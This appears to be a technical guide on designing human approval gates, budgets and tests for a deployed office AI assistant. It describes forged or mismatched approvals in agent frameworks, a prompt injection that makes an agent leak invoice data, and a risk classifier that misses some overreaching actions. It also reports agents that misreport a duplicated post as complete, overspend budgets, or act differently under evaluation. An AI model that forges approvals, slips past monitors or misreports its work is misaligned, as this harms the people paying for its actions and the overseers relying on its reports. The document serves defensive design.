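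In Vercel's AI SDK, a signed approval for one set of fields could pass the check for another, because the code joined the fields with line breaks and a tool's name or a call's identifier could itself contain one. According to NewReleases' *github vercel/ai ai@7.0.36*, a copy of the release note, Vercel switched to a JSON encoding that marks where each field ends. Old signatures still work if none of their fields contains a line break, so the upgrade didn't cancel every pending approval.

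Two other projects suggest useful additions. TanStack's *Approval Flow Processing*, from a group of open-source web libraries, also ties an approval to digests of the tool's schemas. If a developer changes the amount field from dollars to cents while an order is waiting, the stored "140" now means $1.40 instead of $140, and a schema digest reveals the change. ai-tool-guard's *Approval Workflows*, the documentation of a small open-source library, lets the approver change the arguments. If the manager reduces the order to three headsets, the harness has to tie the approval to her version and check that version.

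#### When the digest is worth having

A harness that keeps its pending calls and approvals in a private store can compare the fields directly and skip the digest. The digest is useful when an approval passes through a browser, an email link or another company's service, or when somebody besides the harness can write to the store. The key must then stay out of all those places and out of the model's context. If a separate team runs the buying tool, a public-key signature may be a better choice, since it lets the tool verify approvals without being able to create them.

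### The checks that Google and Vercel added

Google introduced tool confirmation in its Agent Development Kit (ADK) in September 2025, according to NewReleases' *github google/adk-python v1.14.0* (2025). According to Google's documentation, when a developer sets `require_confirmation=True` on a tool, ADK asks the user for a yes or no. ZenML, a company that integrates with ADK, explains in its guide *Google ADK* that the kit uses an identifier to match each answer to its question.

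The identifier shows which question an answer belongs to, but someone who could add events to the session history could write an answer as well. NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, describes how such a person could forge a confirmation and run a tool without authorisation. ADK hadn't checked three things before running the tool:

- whether the tool belonged to the agent that was running
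- whether the tool needed confirmation at all
- whether the confirmed call matched the original call in the history

Google added all three checks in version 2.5.0. Without the third, an approval for four headsets could release an order for forty. The other two prevent the confirmation code from becoming a second way to run any tool in the application. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and OSV classifies it as incorrect authorisation. The record came out on July 29, so a team that waited for vulnerability alerts stayed exposed for 13 days after the fix was available.

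The new check compares the confirmation with the session history, so it's only as reliable as that history. None of the three checks covers who gave the approval, how old it is or whether the facts have changed. A company that needs a manager's approval has to add checks for these itself.

Vercel's AI SDK had a similar problem, made worse by the SDK accepting the conversation from the browser. The server rebuilt approved tool calls from the submitted messages and ran them without checking them again. NewReleases' *github vercel/ai ai@6.0.202* lists the June 2026 fixes. The server now checks the arguments against the tool's schema, rechecks whether the tool needs approval and, if the developer has set a secret key, verifies an HMAC signature. The Hacker News reports that Vercel credited Claude and Anthropic's security team.

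The signature is optional. Without it, the server can confirm that an order is well formed and needs approval, but it has no proof that it ever asked anyone about that order. Vercel's *AI SDK 7* announcement recommends signatures for higher-risk approvals. An application that takes its history from the browser and has a tool that spends money should require them.

A valid signature ties the original arguments to the approval request and so protects them while the request is in the browser, but it doesn't identify the person who clicked the button. The signature is therefore enough if the employee may approve her own purchase, but not if the company wants her manager to decide.

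A signature check can also fail when no one has tampered with the approval. Vercel's *AI_InvalidToolApprovalSignatureError* page lists three possible causes: the caller invented the approval, someone changed the arguments, or the server's key changed while the approval was pending. To avoid the third, an operator who replaces the key should keep accepting the old key until every approval signed with it has expired.

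Vercel's gate has two gaps that a developer could easily miss. According to Vercel's *Tool Approvals* documentation, the gate covers only tools that the SDK runs, so it doesn't check tools that the model provider runs on its own servers. Tools also run without approval unless the developer gives them a rule. If someone adds a refund tool and forgets the rule, the assistant can issue refunds without approval. The office assistant's permission check is safer because it denies unknown tools.

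### Where frameworks attach the pause

Frameworks differ in what they pause for human approval. Deng and colleagues group OpenAI's Agents SDK with Google's ADK, which pauses a tool call for confirmation, and they group LangGraph with frameworks that pause a workflow step. For Microsoft's AutoGen, they cite its documentation on saving the state of a run, which can keep an order on hold but isn't an approval.

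| Framework | What a person's answer applies to | What happened to genuine approvals in tests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | A tool call | None lost in comparable runs |
| Google ADK | A tool call | One of two lost when both answers arrived together |
| LangGraph | A workflow step | None lost in comparable runs |
| Microsoft AutoGen | Saved state; the builder supplies the approval | Not tested |

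A paused tool call already has a name and arguments, so the harness can tie the approval to that exact call. But a workflow step might contain several tool calls, or determine their arguments only after the pause. A builder who uses LangGraph should therefore prepare the exact purchase before the pause and make sure that nothing after the pause can change it.

The results in the table come from only three retail tasks, repeated under several conditions. They cover only honest answers, so they show whether an approved action went ahead but not whether the framework would have rejected a forged approval.

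Frameworks also differ in how they handle unanswered approval requests. Convex's *Tool Approval* documentation describes automatically denying a request if the agent starts unrelated work before anyone answers. This prevents a forgotten request from resurfacing days later, but an employee who asks the office assistant something else while her manager is in a meeting would have to submit the order again.

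### What an informed approval requires

The gate can prove that a manager approved this exact order, but not that she understood it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 59 papers, 21 production systems and 26 security plugins as of April 2026. Fifteen of the 21 systems asked a person for approval during a run, but none had a model check each action against the user's original request, an approach popular among researchers.

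They conclude that human decisions are more fundamental than automated checks, and their reasons are mostly convincing. A checking model can't determine from "Fix this bug" which files are off limits, and no amount of intelligence can recover a preference the user never expressed. Text that misleads the agent may also mislead the checking model.

Wang, Li and Tian's appeal to industry practice is weaker. Vendors may use approval prompts because they're easy to build or because they move responsibility to the user, and neither reason is evidence that the prompts work. They also state that no deployed system relies on a model alone to judge whether an action is safe. Michael and Roesner describe an "auto mode" in Claude Code in which a model decides whether to approve each action, so that claim is no longer true and may never have been.

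Both surveys find the available choices unsatisfactory. Wang, Li and Tian note that a single refactoring task can produce dozens of approval prompts, more than most people will read. In the commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tested, the alternative to frequent prompts was often a reviewing model that users couldn't inspect and sometimes couldn't turn off. Of the 21 research proposals in their survey, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission after granting it.

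#### How often people notice a problem

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when an agent deceives them. They recruited 303 participants online and gave each three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, answering email or planning a trip. An attack had compromised the agent in every task. Afterwards, participants reported whether they had noticed anything unusual, and "unsure" counted as noticing.

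Each participant saw one of three kinds of warning:

| Warning | Participants | Noticed something |
|---|---|---|
| A disclaimer at the start | 183 | 8.6% |
| A reminder next to each reply | 60 | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the task | 60 | 25.0% |

Far fewer people could explain what was wrong. Of those who saw the disclaimer, 2.7% correctly identified the attack. The figure for those who saw the interrupting alert appears to be 17.2%, though the paper labels these numbers inconsistently.

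The paper also describes balanced groups of 101, 103 and 99 people in its method, but its results use the uneven sizes above, which are probably right. If 60 people each do three of nine tasks, there are 20 people per task on average, and the rates reported for single tasks with the alert, such as 15%, 40% and 50%, are all whole numbers of people out of 20. With groups this small, the difference between 20% and 25% could easily be chance, but the gap between the disclaimer and the alert is less likely to be.

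These rates don't measure the share of bad purchases that a manager would catch. The participants were busy with a task, and nobody asked them to approve a particular action. A manager looking at one order with a price on it might do much better. On the other hand, the alert appeared only when the agent's output was suspicious, while an ordinary approval prompt looks the same whether the order is good or bad.

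The results for single tasks are more useful for designing a prompt. With the alert, the share of people who noticed a problem rose from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task and from 6.3% to 40% in a cover letter task. It rose only from 7.9% to 15% in the travel task and from 9.3% to 15% in the email task. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. People can see at a glance that a letter is poor, but they have to look up other fares to spot an inflated one. With twenty people per task, the evidence is weak, but the explanation makes sense.

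Technical experience didn't seem to help. Among people who saw only the disclaimer, 6.8% of those with an IT or coding background noticed a problem, compared with 9.6% of the others. This 2.8-point gap may be due to chance, though Li and colleagues call it an "expert's paradox". Nothing in these results suggests that making a software engineer the approver would solve the problem.

Participants who saw the reminder or the alert but missed the attack often said they trusted the agent more afterwards, because they took the warnings as a sign of a careful product. A general caution on the purchase prompt, such as "AI can make mistakes", could therefore reassure the manager instead of making her look more closely.

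#### What the prompt should show

The prompt should do the checking that the manager would otherwise have to do herself. For the headset order, it might read:

> **Buy 4 headsets from Northgate Supplies for $140.00?**
> The catalogue price is $35.00 each. Northgate is on Finance's approved list.
> Employee 204 typed: "order four headsets and email the confirmation to Dana".
> You are seeing this because the total is over $100.
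> The assistant read Northgate's website before proposing this order.

Every line comes from a record outside the model. The manager can compare the order with the employee's own words without opening another window. If the model's order had been for six headsets, the prompt could mark the difference between "four" and "6" so she wouldn't have to spot it. She can see from the last line that outside text may have influenced the order, which matters more when the request was vague.

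Prompts for other tools should show different facts. An email prompt should show every recipient's full address, since a name like "Dana" could refer to more than one person. A prompt to delete temporary files should list or at least count them, and show whether the company can restore them. If the list is too long to read, the manager can't give informed approval for all of it, so the harness should split the job or limit it in code.

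Even with a good prompt, approvers will miss some bad orders. If managers caught three out of four, which would be three times the best overall rate in the study, a quarter would still go through. The company therefore needs to keep the catalogue check, the approved-supplier list and the spending limit after it adds a human approver.

### Who is responsible for a misleading prompt

In July 2026 the security company Wiz reported that some AI coding assistants showed developers one file in the approval prompt and then wrote to another (Infosecurity Magazine, *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*, 2026). Wiz had told the six vendors earlier in the year, and the vendors disagreed about whose problem it was.

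Amazon, Google and Cursor treated the behaviour as a vulnerability and fixed it. Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the reports but hadn't released a fix when Wiz published. Anthropic disputed that Claude Code had a vulnerability. It argued that a user who trusts a folder and approves an edit is responsible for that decision, which puts the case "outside our threat model".

Anthropic's view has some merit. A stranger's folder can deceive a developer in many ways, and no vendor can check every file for traps. Claude Code's users decide whether to trust a folder before they approve any edits in it, and that decision would mean little if the vendor remained responsible for everything inside.

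But the vendor's software, not the folder, produces the approval prompt. At that point the software can check which file it is about to change, and the developer usually can't. Trust in a folder also doesn't obviously extend to files outside it. Wiz advised vendors to resolve the real target of a write before asking for approval and to flag any write outside the project. Three vendors released fixes, which suggests that the change is practical.

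AWS's similar position on Strands is easier to defend because a developer can find out where her application's messages come from, whereas a person looking at an approval prompt can rely only on what the prompt shows.

A sensible division would make the vendor responsible for showing the real action and the approver responsible for judging it. The company that runs the assistant can't wait for vendors to agree to this, because it pays for the headsets either way. It should test whether its prompts match what the tools do, and repeat the test after each upgrade. The prompt text stored in step 3 also helps settle individual cases. If the prompt showed four headsets and the harness bought forty, the manager who approved the purchase did nothing wrong.

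## Handling rapid, repeated and batched requests

A manager who gets one purchase prompt a day has time to compare it with what the employee typed, but if she gets a hundred an hour, she may approve them without reading. Even if she reads every prompt carefully, high volume also causes a software problem, because checks that run at the same time can each miss a purchase that another is about to allow.

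### Why people stop reading prompts

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. The user's review, or the lack of one, contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically, for example because the user had turned on a "YOLO mode" that stops all prompts. In 31, including some of the same reports, the confirmation prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

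People chose to publish these reports, so 105 in 290 isn't an estimate of how often review fails. The split is still useful to builders, because a clearer prompt can't help someone who has turned prompts off.

Users who keep the prompts on approve nearly all of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* puts the approval rate at 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts it at 97%. These rates don't prove that users approve without reading, since most commands are harmless and deserve approval. Users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, so they don't approve everything, though some may simply have preferred another approach.

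An experiment that Anthropic commissioned gives better evidence. While 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, a research vendor replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Part of that drop may reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since people who click quickly get there sooner. The testers also weren't protecting their own files, and Anthropic published the result to support a product change. Even so, real users would have to refuse dangerous commands several times as often for prompts like these to be an adequate safeguard.

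Experienced users also let more actions through without a prompt. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users fully auto-approve about 20% of Claude Code sessions, and that this share passes 40% by about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That can work for code, which a developer can often restore, but once the office assistant has placed an order, it is too late to interrupt it.

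Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found a similar shift among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second. The number of comments per review fell by 22% between their earliest and latest reviews. The median delay before a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which may mean that requests were piling up. Yu and colleagues can't show that repetition caused the change, because the agents may also have improved and the study didn't measure code quality directly.

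### How many requests one reviewer can handle

Suppose the company's assistants send one manager 120 requests an hour, and she needs 45 seconds to check each one. She can handle 3,600/45 = 80 an hour, so the queue grows by 40 every hour. After eight hours, 320 requests are waiting, and she needs another four hours to clear them if no more arrive. To keep up, she would have to cut each check to 30 seconds.

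Faster decisions tend to be worse. In an experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), people took a median of 16.3 seconds to answer a basic prompt and 33.2 seconds to answer the most effective one. At those speeds, a reviewer could answer roughly 220 requests an hour with the basic prompt or 108 with the most effective one. A reviewer using the basic prompt could therefore keep up with the company's load, but people who used it approved 55% of unsafe requests, compared with 24% for the most effective prompt.

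Cutting the load to exactly 80 requests an hour wouldn't be enough, because requests arrive in bursts and the manager can't recover the time she spends waiting. If requests arrive at random and review times follow an exponential distribution, the average wait before she starts on a request is

W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × 45 seconds

where ρ is the share of her capacity in use. At 72 requests an hour, ρ is 0.9 and the average wait is nearly seven minutes. At 48 an hour, it is just over one minute.

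The harness should leave orders on hold when the queue is full, and it should never count silence as approval. It can also limit each session to a few open requests, so that one assistant stuck in a loop can't fill the queue and block everyone else's requests. A second reviewer would raise capacity to 160 an hour. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists other remedies for fatigue, including moving reviewers between tasks and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from an approval.

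Yu and colleagues suggest a second inspection after a long run of approvals by the same person. This rule will also flag some careful reviewers. If 97% of requests are fine, a perfect reviewer has a 22% chance of approving any given 50 requests in a row (0.97^50). An occasional fake request that can't execute is a more direct test of whether the reviewer is still reading.

### Standing approvals

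A standing approval, such as "always allow", reduces the number of prompts by covering future tool calls as well as the current one. Users can easily make one far too broad. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing some shell commands. It also reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as broad. If all three figures are shares of active users, almost everyone who made such a rule made a very broad one.

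Asking people to set rules in advance doesn't necessarily produce better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants decided whether to approve each action, some relied on a model's review, and some set an "allow", "ask" or "never" rule for each of four categories, such as spending money.

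The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but they blocked fewer unrequested actions. The share blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than with individual approval (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than with the model's review. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 at a prompt. Because the three designs differed in several ways, the experiment can't explain why people with fewer prompts made worse decisions. It is still good evidence that reducing the number of prompts doesn't improve safety by itself.

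A harness might instead offer a standing approval after the manager has approved several similar orders. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against inferring such a preference, because repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. The harness can propose a rule, but the manager should confirm its exact limits:

```yaml
tool: buy
supplier: Northgate Supplies
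items: headsets
max_per_order: 200 dollars
max_total: 600 dollars
expires: 2026-10-31
approver: employee 310
```

Narrow fields keep a routine decision about headsets from becoming permission to buy laptops. The expiry date requires the manager to reconsider the rule eventually, which adds a prompt. The total limits what the assistant can spend if something goes wrong before then, but only if the harness counts correctly.

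### Two purchases at the same moment

Suppose the company replaces its limit on single orders with a daily limit, so the assistant may spend up to $100 a day in total without approval. An employee then asks for two $60 desk lamps from different suppliers.

A check on individual orders allows both, because $60 is less than $100. A running total stops the second, because $60 + $60 = $120. But models can request several tool calls in one reply, and a harness may run them in parallel:

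| Step | First lamp | Second lamp | Stored total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check reads $0 | | $0 |
| 2 | | Check reads $0 | $0 |
| 3 | $0 + $60 is allowed; harness buys and stores $60 | | $60 |
| 4 | | $0 + $60 is allowed; harness buys and stores $60 | $60 |

The assistant has spent $120, but the stored total is only $60, so a further $40 order would also pass. This is a race condition, an error in which two overlapping operations each rely on a value the other is about to change. It could also happen without an attacker, if two employees ordered at the same time.

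The repair is to check the limit and reserve the money in one atomic step, meaning that no other operation can run between the two. In a database with ordinary row locking, a single statement can do this, with amounts in cents:

```sql
UPDATE budget
SET reserved = reserved + 6000
WHERE day = '2026-10-07'
  AND spent + reserved + 6000 <= 10000;
```

The first lamp's request changes the row, so the harness can place the order. The second request has to wait for that change, and by then 6,000 cents are already reserved. Another 6,000 would bring the total to 12,000, which is over the 10,000 limit, so the second request leaves the row unchanged and the harness holds the order for approval. A lock in the harness's own memory would not be enough if the harness ran on two servers.

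After a purchase, the harness moves the amount from `reserved` to `spent`. If the supplier definitely refused the order, the harness releases the money. If the outcome is unknown, the reservation has to stay, or the assistant could spend the same $60 again while the first order is still going through. *Agent libOS* (2026) applies a similar rule to computing resources, charging the maximum when nobody can measure what an operation used. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) adds that a reservation should include any amount by which the provider may exceed the limit. If a supplier can add up to $8 for delivery, the harness should reserve $68.

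*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which agents overspent, mostly on model calls, and tests what happens when several agents share a budget. An unlocked counter exceeded the limit in all 30 trials, while three more careful designs, including a locked counter, never did. The test forced the agents to overlap, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

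Reserving money also makes it unavailable for other uses. The cost of a model call is hard to know in advance, and Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual amount. More exact estimates added about one to two seconds per call. The amount to reserve is easier to determine for purchases because the catalogue lists the price.

If one agent delegates work to another, the harness can divide the budget between them. In *Concordat* (2026), a framework for running agents, the second agent's allowance comes out of the first's, so they can't both spend it. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a transfer could increase the first agent's allowance. The next version rejected negative amounts.

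### Approving part of a batch

A batch prompt lets the manager review several orders together, but the harness should store a separate decision for each one. If she approves three of five orders, the harness creates three approvals, each tied to one exact order, and records two rejections. If it stored only "batch approved", the two rejected orders could also go through. Any order that the assistant adds after she opens the prompt needs a new request, even if she pressed "Approve all".

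Rejecting one item can change the others. If Northgate offers 10% off for buying everything on the list, the three remaining orders will cost more than the prompt showed, and the manager has to approve the new prices. An adapter may also be useless without the headset she rejected. The assistant should declare such dependencies before asking for approval, so the prompt can present linked items as a single choice.

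The harness also has to reserve money for each item as it runs. Three orders that fit the budget when the manager opened the prompt may no longer fit when she answers if another employee has spent part of the budget in the meantime. The harness then holds the remaining orders and reports which orders have already gone through. It shouldn't describe the whole batch as complete or failed.

Answers to approval requests can also be lost. In Google's ADK, two answers arrived together and one was lost. The harness should therefore check that every approval request in the batch has a recorded outcome.

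### Retries and resumed runs

After a timeout, checking whether the first request went through before retrying doesn't always prevent a duplicate. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish an announcement on LinkedIn and got a timeout. The agent listed the recent posts and then published again. The original request took effect later, so the announcement appeared twice, and the agent reported that the task was complete.

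An idempotency key prevents this. The harness sends this identifier with an order, and the supplier carries out only the first order with a given key and returns the original order number for any repeats. In another test, the same model had included a key from the start, so its retry after a timeout was safe. But protection against paying twice shouldn't depend on the agent including a key, so the harness should create the key and save it before contacting the supplier.

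A resumed run can still place a duplicate order despite the key. Suppose the harness crashes after ordering the headsets but before saving the result, then restarts from an earlier checkpoint. Repeating the stored call with the stored key won't place a second order, but if the harness calls the model again, the model may produce a new call with a new identifier. A key based on that identifier would also be new, and the company would receive eight headsets.

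The harness can avoid this by basing the key on the employee's message and the order line, which stay the same after a restart. If she asks for four more headsets in a later message, that order gets a new key. The harness should reuse the saved results of steps that finished before the crash. Retrying an approved order with the same key doesn't need a second approval, since it can't cause a second purchase.

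Some suppliers don't support these keys, and those that do may discard them after a while. In either case, the harness should mark an uncertain order as "outcome unknown", keep the money reserved and ask a person to check with the supplier. Checking is slow, but it only happens after a failure.

### Acting on information that has changed

Even a single order can go wrong if the facts change between the check and the purchase. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) present what they describe as the first study of this error in agents based on language models. They examined the correct sequence of tool calls for 66 tasks from AgentDojo, an existing benchmark covering banking, travel and office work. In 56 tasks, a later call relied on information that could have changed since an earlier call retrieved it.

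They tested three defences, mainly with GPT-4o:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tools detected 25% of vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions, and 14% in the agent's plans.
- Combining two tools into one reduced the average gap between the check and the action from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in the Slack tasks.

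With all three defences, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. That is a difference of about three on 66 tasks, which is weak evidence of an improvement. The reduction in the time gap is much clearer. A fused tool removes the model's thinking time between the two steps, which is usually the longest part of the gap.

This helps little when the delay comes from human approval. If a price changes at random once an hour on average, it has a 0.05% chance of changing during a 1.70-second gap, but a 63% chance of changing while an order waits an hour for the manager. An attacker who can choose when the change happens can exploit even the short gap. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes follow-up work on ten open-source browser agents that found the same weakness, in which a page can change between the agent's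 plan and its click.

The approval's state version catches changes that the harness knows about. To guard against changes at the supplier, the harness can put a condition in the order itself, such as "four headsets, at no more than $35.00 each". The supplier then checks the price and accepts the order in one step. If a supplier can't do this, the harness should fetch the price again just before buying, although the price could still change in the short time between the two steps.

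### Reducing the number of prompts

The simplest way to reduce approval fatigue is to stop asking users to approve actions that can't do much harm. A sandbox can make this possible, but it takes work to configure and can block legitimate tasks. Zhong and colleagues found that when a sandbox blocks a command, some harnesses offer to rerun it outside the sandbox, and that repeated offers push users to disable the sandbox.

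YoloFS lets the agent change files in a staging area and asks the user to review the result at the end. It asks immediately only when the agent tries to reach something sensitive, such as a secret key, because nobody can undo a leak. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. An office assistant could similarly collect orders in a draft basket for the user to review once a day. Neither kind of review protects a user who approves a long list without reading it.

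#### Screening by risk

Claude Code's auto mode goes further to reduce prompts. It lets the agent read and search files, and edit files inside the project, without further checks. A model reviews most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests. This reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something harmful. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, control returns to the user.

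The model reviews each action in two stages. A quick filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions, and a slower check of the flagged ones reduced this to 0.4%. But the full system missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few examples, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as authorisation.

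In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so combining the two would have raised the rate to 89.6%. People might do better if they saw only a few suspicious prompts, but the experiment didn't test that. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

As a compromise, the office assistant could use a similar quick filter. If it flagged 8.5% of 120 requests an hour, the manager would see about ten, which would take her less than eight minutes. The rate for purchases may be quite different, so the company would have to measure it.

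#### Plans, limits and other remedies

Approving a plan can replace a series of prompts with one. The higher rejection rate for plans is modest evidence that people think about them more. But the approval doesn't limit what the agent does unless code enforces the plan. If a manager approves a plan to buy equipment for three new employees, the harness could store the permitted suppliers, items and total cost, and send any purchase outside those limits back to the manager for approval.

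| Remedy | What it reduces | Cost | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox or staging area | Prompts about reversible actions | Setup work and blocked tasks | Leaks, sent emails and completed purchases |
| Screening by risk | Prompts about routine actions | Extra model calls | Dangerous actions that the model misses |
| Approval of plans | Prompts for each step | Code to enforce the plan | Harmful steps that a vague plan permits |
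| Rate limits | Floods of requests and runaway loops | Delays at busy times | Harmful actions at a normal pace |
| Idempotency keys | Duplicate actions after retries | Storage and support from the supplier | New orders under new keys |
| Expiring standing approvals | Repeated prompts and outdated permissions | Occasional renewal | Misuse before the expiry date |

The office assistant needs idempotency keys and atomic limits even if it produces few prompts, because both prevent errors that no reviewer would see. Rate limits are also easy enough to add from the start. Risk screening makes sense only once there are more requests than people can review properly.

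### Approving the whole workflow

A series of permitted steps can leak data as well as run up spending. Hossain and colleagues describe an agent told to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor "summary totals only". A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads it to copy the full invoice data into a file. When it asks to send that file to the auditor, the tool and the recipient are both permitted, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

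Their system records which files the agent used to create each new one, and treats the new file as possibly containing data from all of them. Before the agent sends anything, a confirmation prompt shows the user's original restriction and the attachment's source, in this case the full invoice data. The reviewer can open the records that trace the attachment to that source.

Hossain and colleagues compared four prompts, each with 20 participants who judged six safe and six unsafe requests:

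| What the prompt contained | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

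Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The effect of organising it differently is uncertain. After adjustment, the last prompt reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When violations depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 with either prompt.

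The system can also use the same records to block actions automatically. In tests with two small open-weight models, this reduced the number of runs with unsafe effects from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 out of 120 for the other. With each model, the agents completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. The system detected 86% of the violations that built up over several steps when it kept track of earlier steps, but only 20% when it didn't. It also needs complete records. When some were missing, blocking every uncertain action reduced the completion rate for legitimate tasks to 76.7%.

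Half of the requests in the human experiment were unsafe, far more than a real reviewer would see, and false alarms matter much more when violations are rare. In a separate test, the system flagged or couldn't classify 7 of 120 safe actions. Suppose one action in 1,000 is a violation and the company checks 10,000 actions. At the tested rates, the system would stop about nine of the ten violations and hold about 580 harmless actions. Reviewing those at 45 seconds each would take more than seven hours, so the company should reserve this check for actions that send sensitive data out or spend significant amounts of money.

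## Testing, stopping and recovering a deployed agent

Controls that work on their own can fail when combined. A spending limit may fail after a restart loses a reservation, and a restored session may bring back a permission that an administrator revoked. The company therefore has to test the whole office assistant and judge it by what reaches the mail server and the supplier. The assistant's own description of what it did isn't enough, because an agent can report success after a mistake, as the one that posted twice on LinkedIn did.

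### Tests based on effects

Each test tries to break one requirement and then looks for the forbidden effect:

| Requirement | What the test does | The test fails if |
|---|---|---|
| No email leaves the company, after any number of compactions | Compacts the history 0, 1, 4 and 10 times, then requests an email to an outside lawyer | The dummy mail server receives a message for an address outside example.com |
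| No tool call runs without a recorded model response | Submits requests and stored histories with calls that the model never made | A dummy tool runs a call that is missing from the recorded replies |
| No restored session has revoked permissions | Revokes a permission, restores an earlier copy of the session and resumes it | The permission still works |
| No purchase over $100 runs without a matching unused approval | Changes an approved order, and presents one approval twice | The dummy supplier receives an order without its own approval |

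The test of recorded responses should use a small program between the harness and the model provider to keep a separate copy of every reply. If the test relied on the harness's ledger, it would pass even when a bug had added false entries to the ledger.

An assistant that crashed at startup would pass all four tests, so each test needs to be paired with a permitted action that must succeed, such as sending an email to a colleague or placing a properly approved order.

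The email test should count attempts as well as deliveries. Chen counted only attempts, which measures the model without the harness's controls. If the assistant attempts to email an outside address in 30 of 100 runs and the domain check blocks all 30, the test passes, but the attempts suggest that compaction is removing rules, including some that no code enforces.

### A harmless place to test

Dummy tools are not enough to make a test safe if the assistant can reach the real internet. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* recounts how a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left Anthropic's test machines online while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. A test environment should block outside connections at the network level and use credentials that don't work in production.

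In October 2026 the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while organisations train and evaluate agents. The document's title refers to "super intelligence" because a September executive order requires federal agencies to use that term for AI. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the document recommends single-use machines and a strict list of permitted network destinations. It also suggests canaries, decoys that reveal when an agent has gone outside its permitted area.

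The dummy supplier should look as much like the real one as possible, because agents may behave differently during an evaluation (*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, Australian Signals Directorate with CISA, the NSA and agencies from Canada, New Zealand and the UK, 2026).

### Varying length, compaction, concurrency and restarts

To vary history length, the tester can replay recorded sessions of 10,000, 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 tokens before the same final request.

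The number of compactions depends on the threshold. Suppose a session adds 200,000 tokens in total and each compaction leaves 5,000. With a threshold of 100,000 tokens the harness compacts twice, and with a threshold of 20,000 it compacts 13 times. The lower threshold also gives the summariser less text each time, so the number of compactions isn't the only difference between the two runs.

Some evaluation tools make these settings easy to change. In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, a tester could write:

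```python
for limit in (20_000, 50_000, 100_000):      # tokens
    agent = react(
        tools=[dummy_email(), dummy_buy()],
        compaction=CompactionSummary(threshold=limit, memory=False))
```

According to UK AISI's *Compaction*, the compaction threshold can be set as a fraction of the context window, with a default of 0.9. Other settings control which model writes the summary, how many recent tool results are kept and what share of messages survives trimming. Inspect changes only what the model sees and keeps the full history, so a tester can compare the two.

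Several of Inspect's defaults could make a rule look safer than it is in production:

- Summary and trim compaction preserve system messages and the task's input. A rule placed there survives every time, so the tester should introduce it later in the session.
- If the agent has a memory tool, Inspect can warn the model to save important notes before compaction. The company should turn this off unless its own harness does the same.
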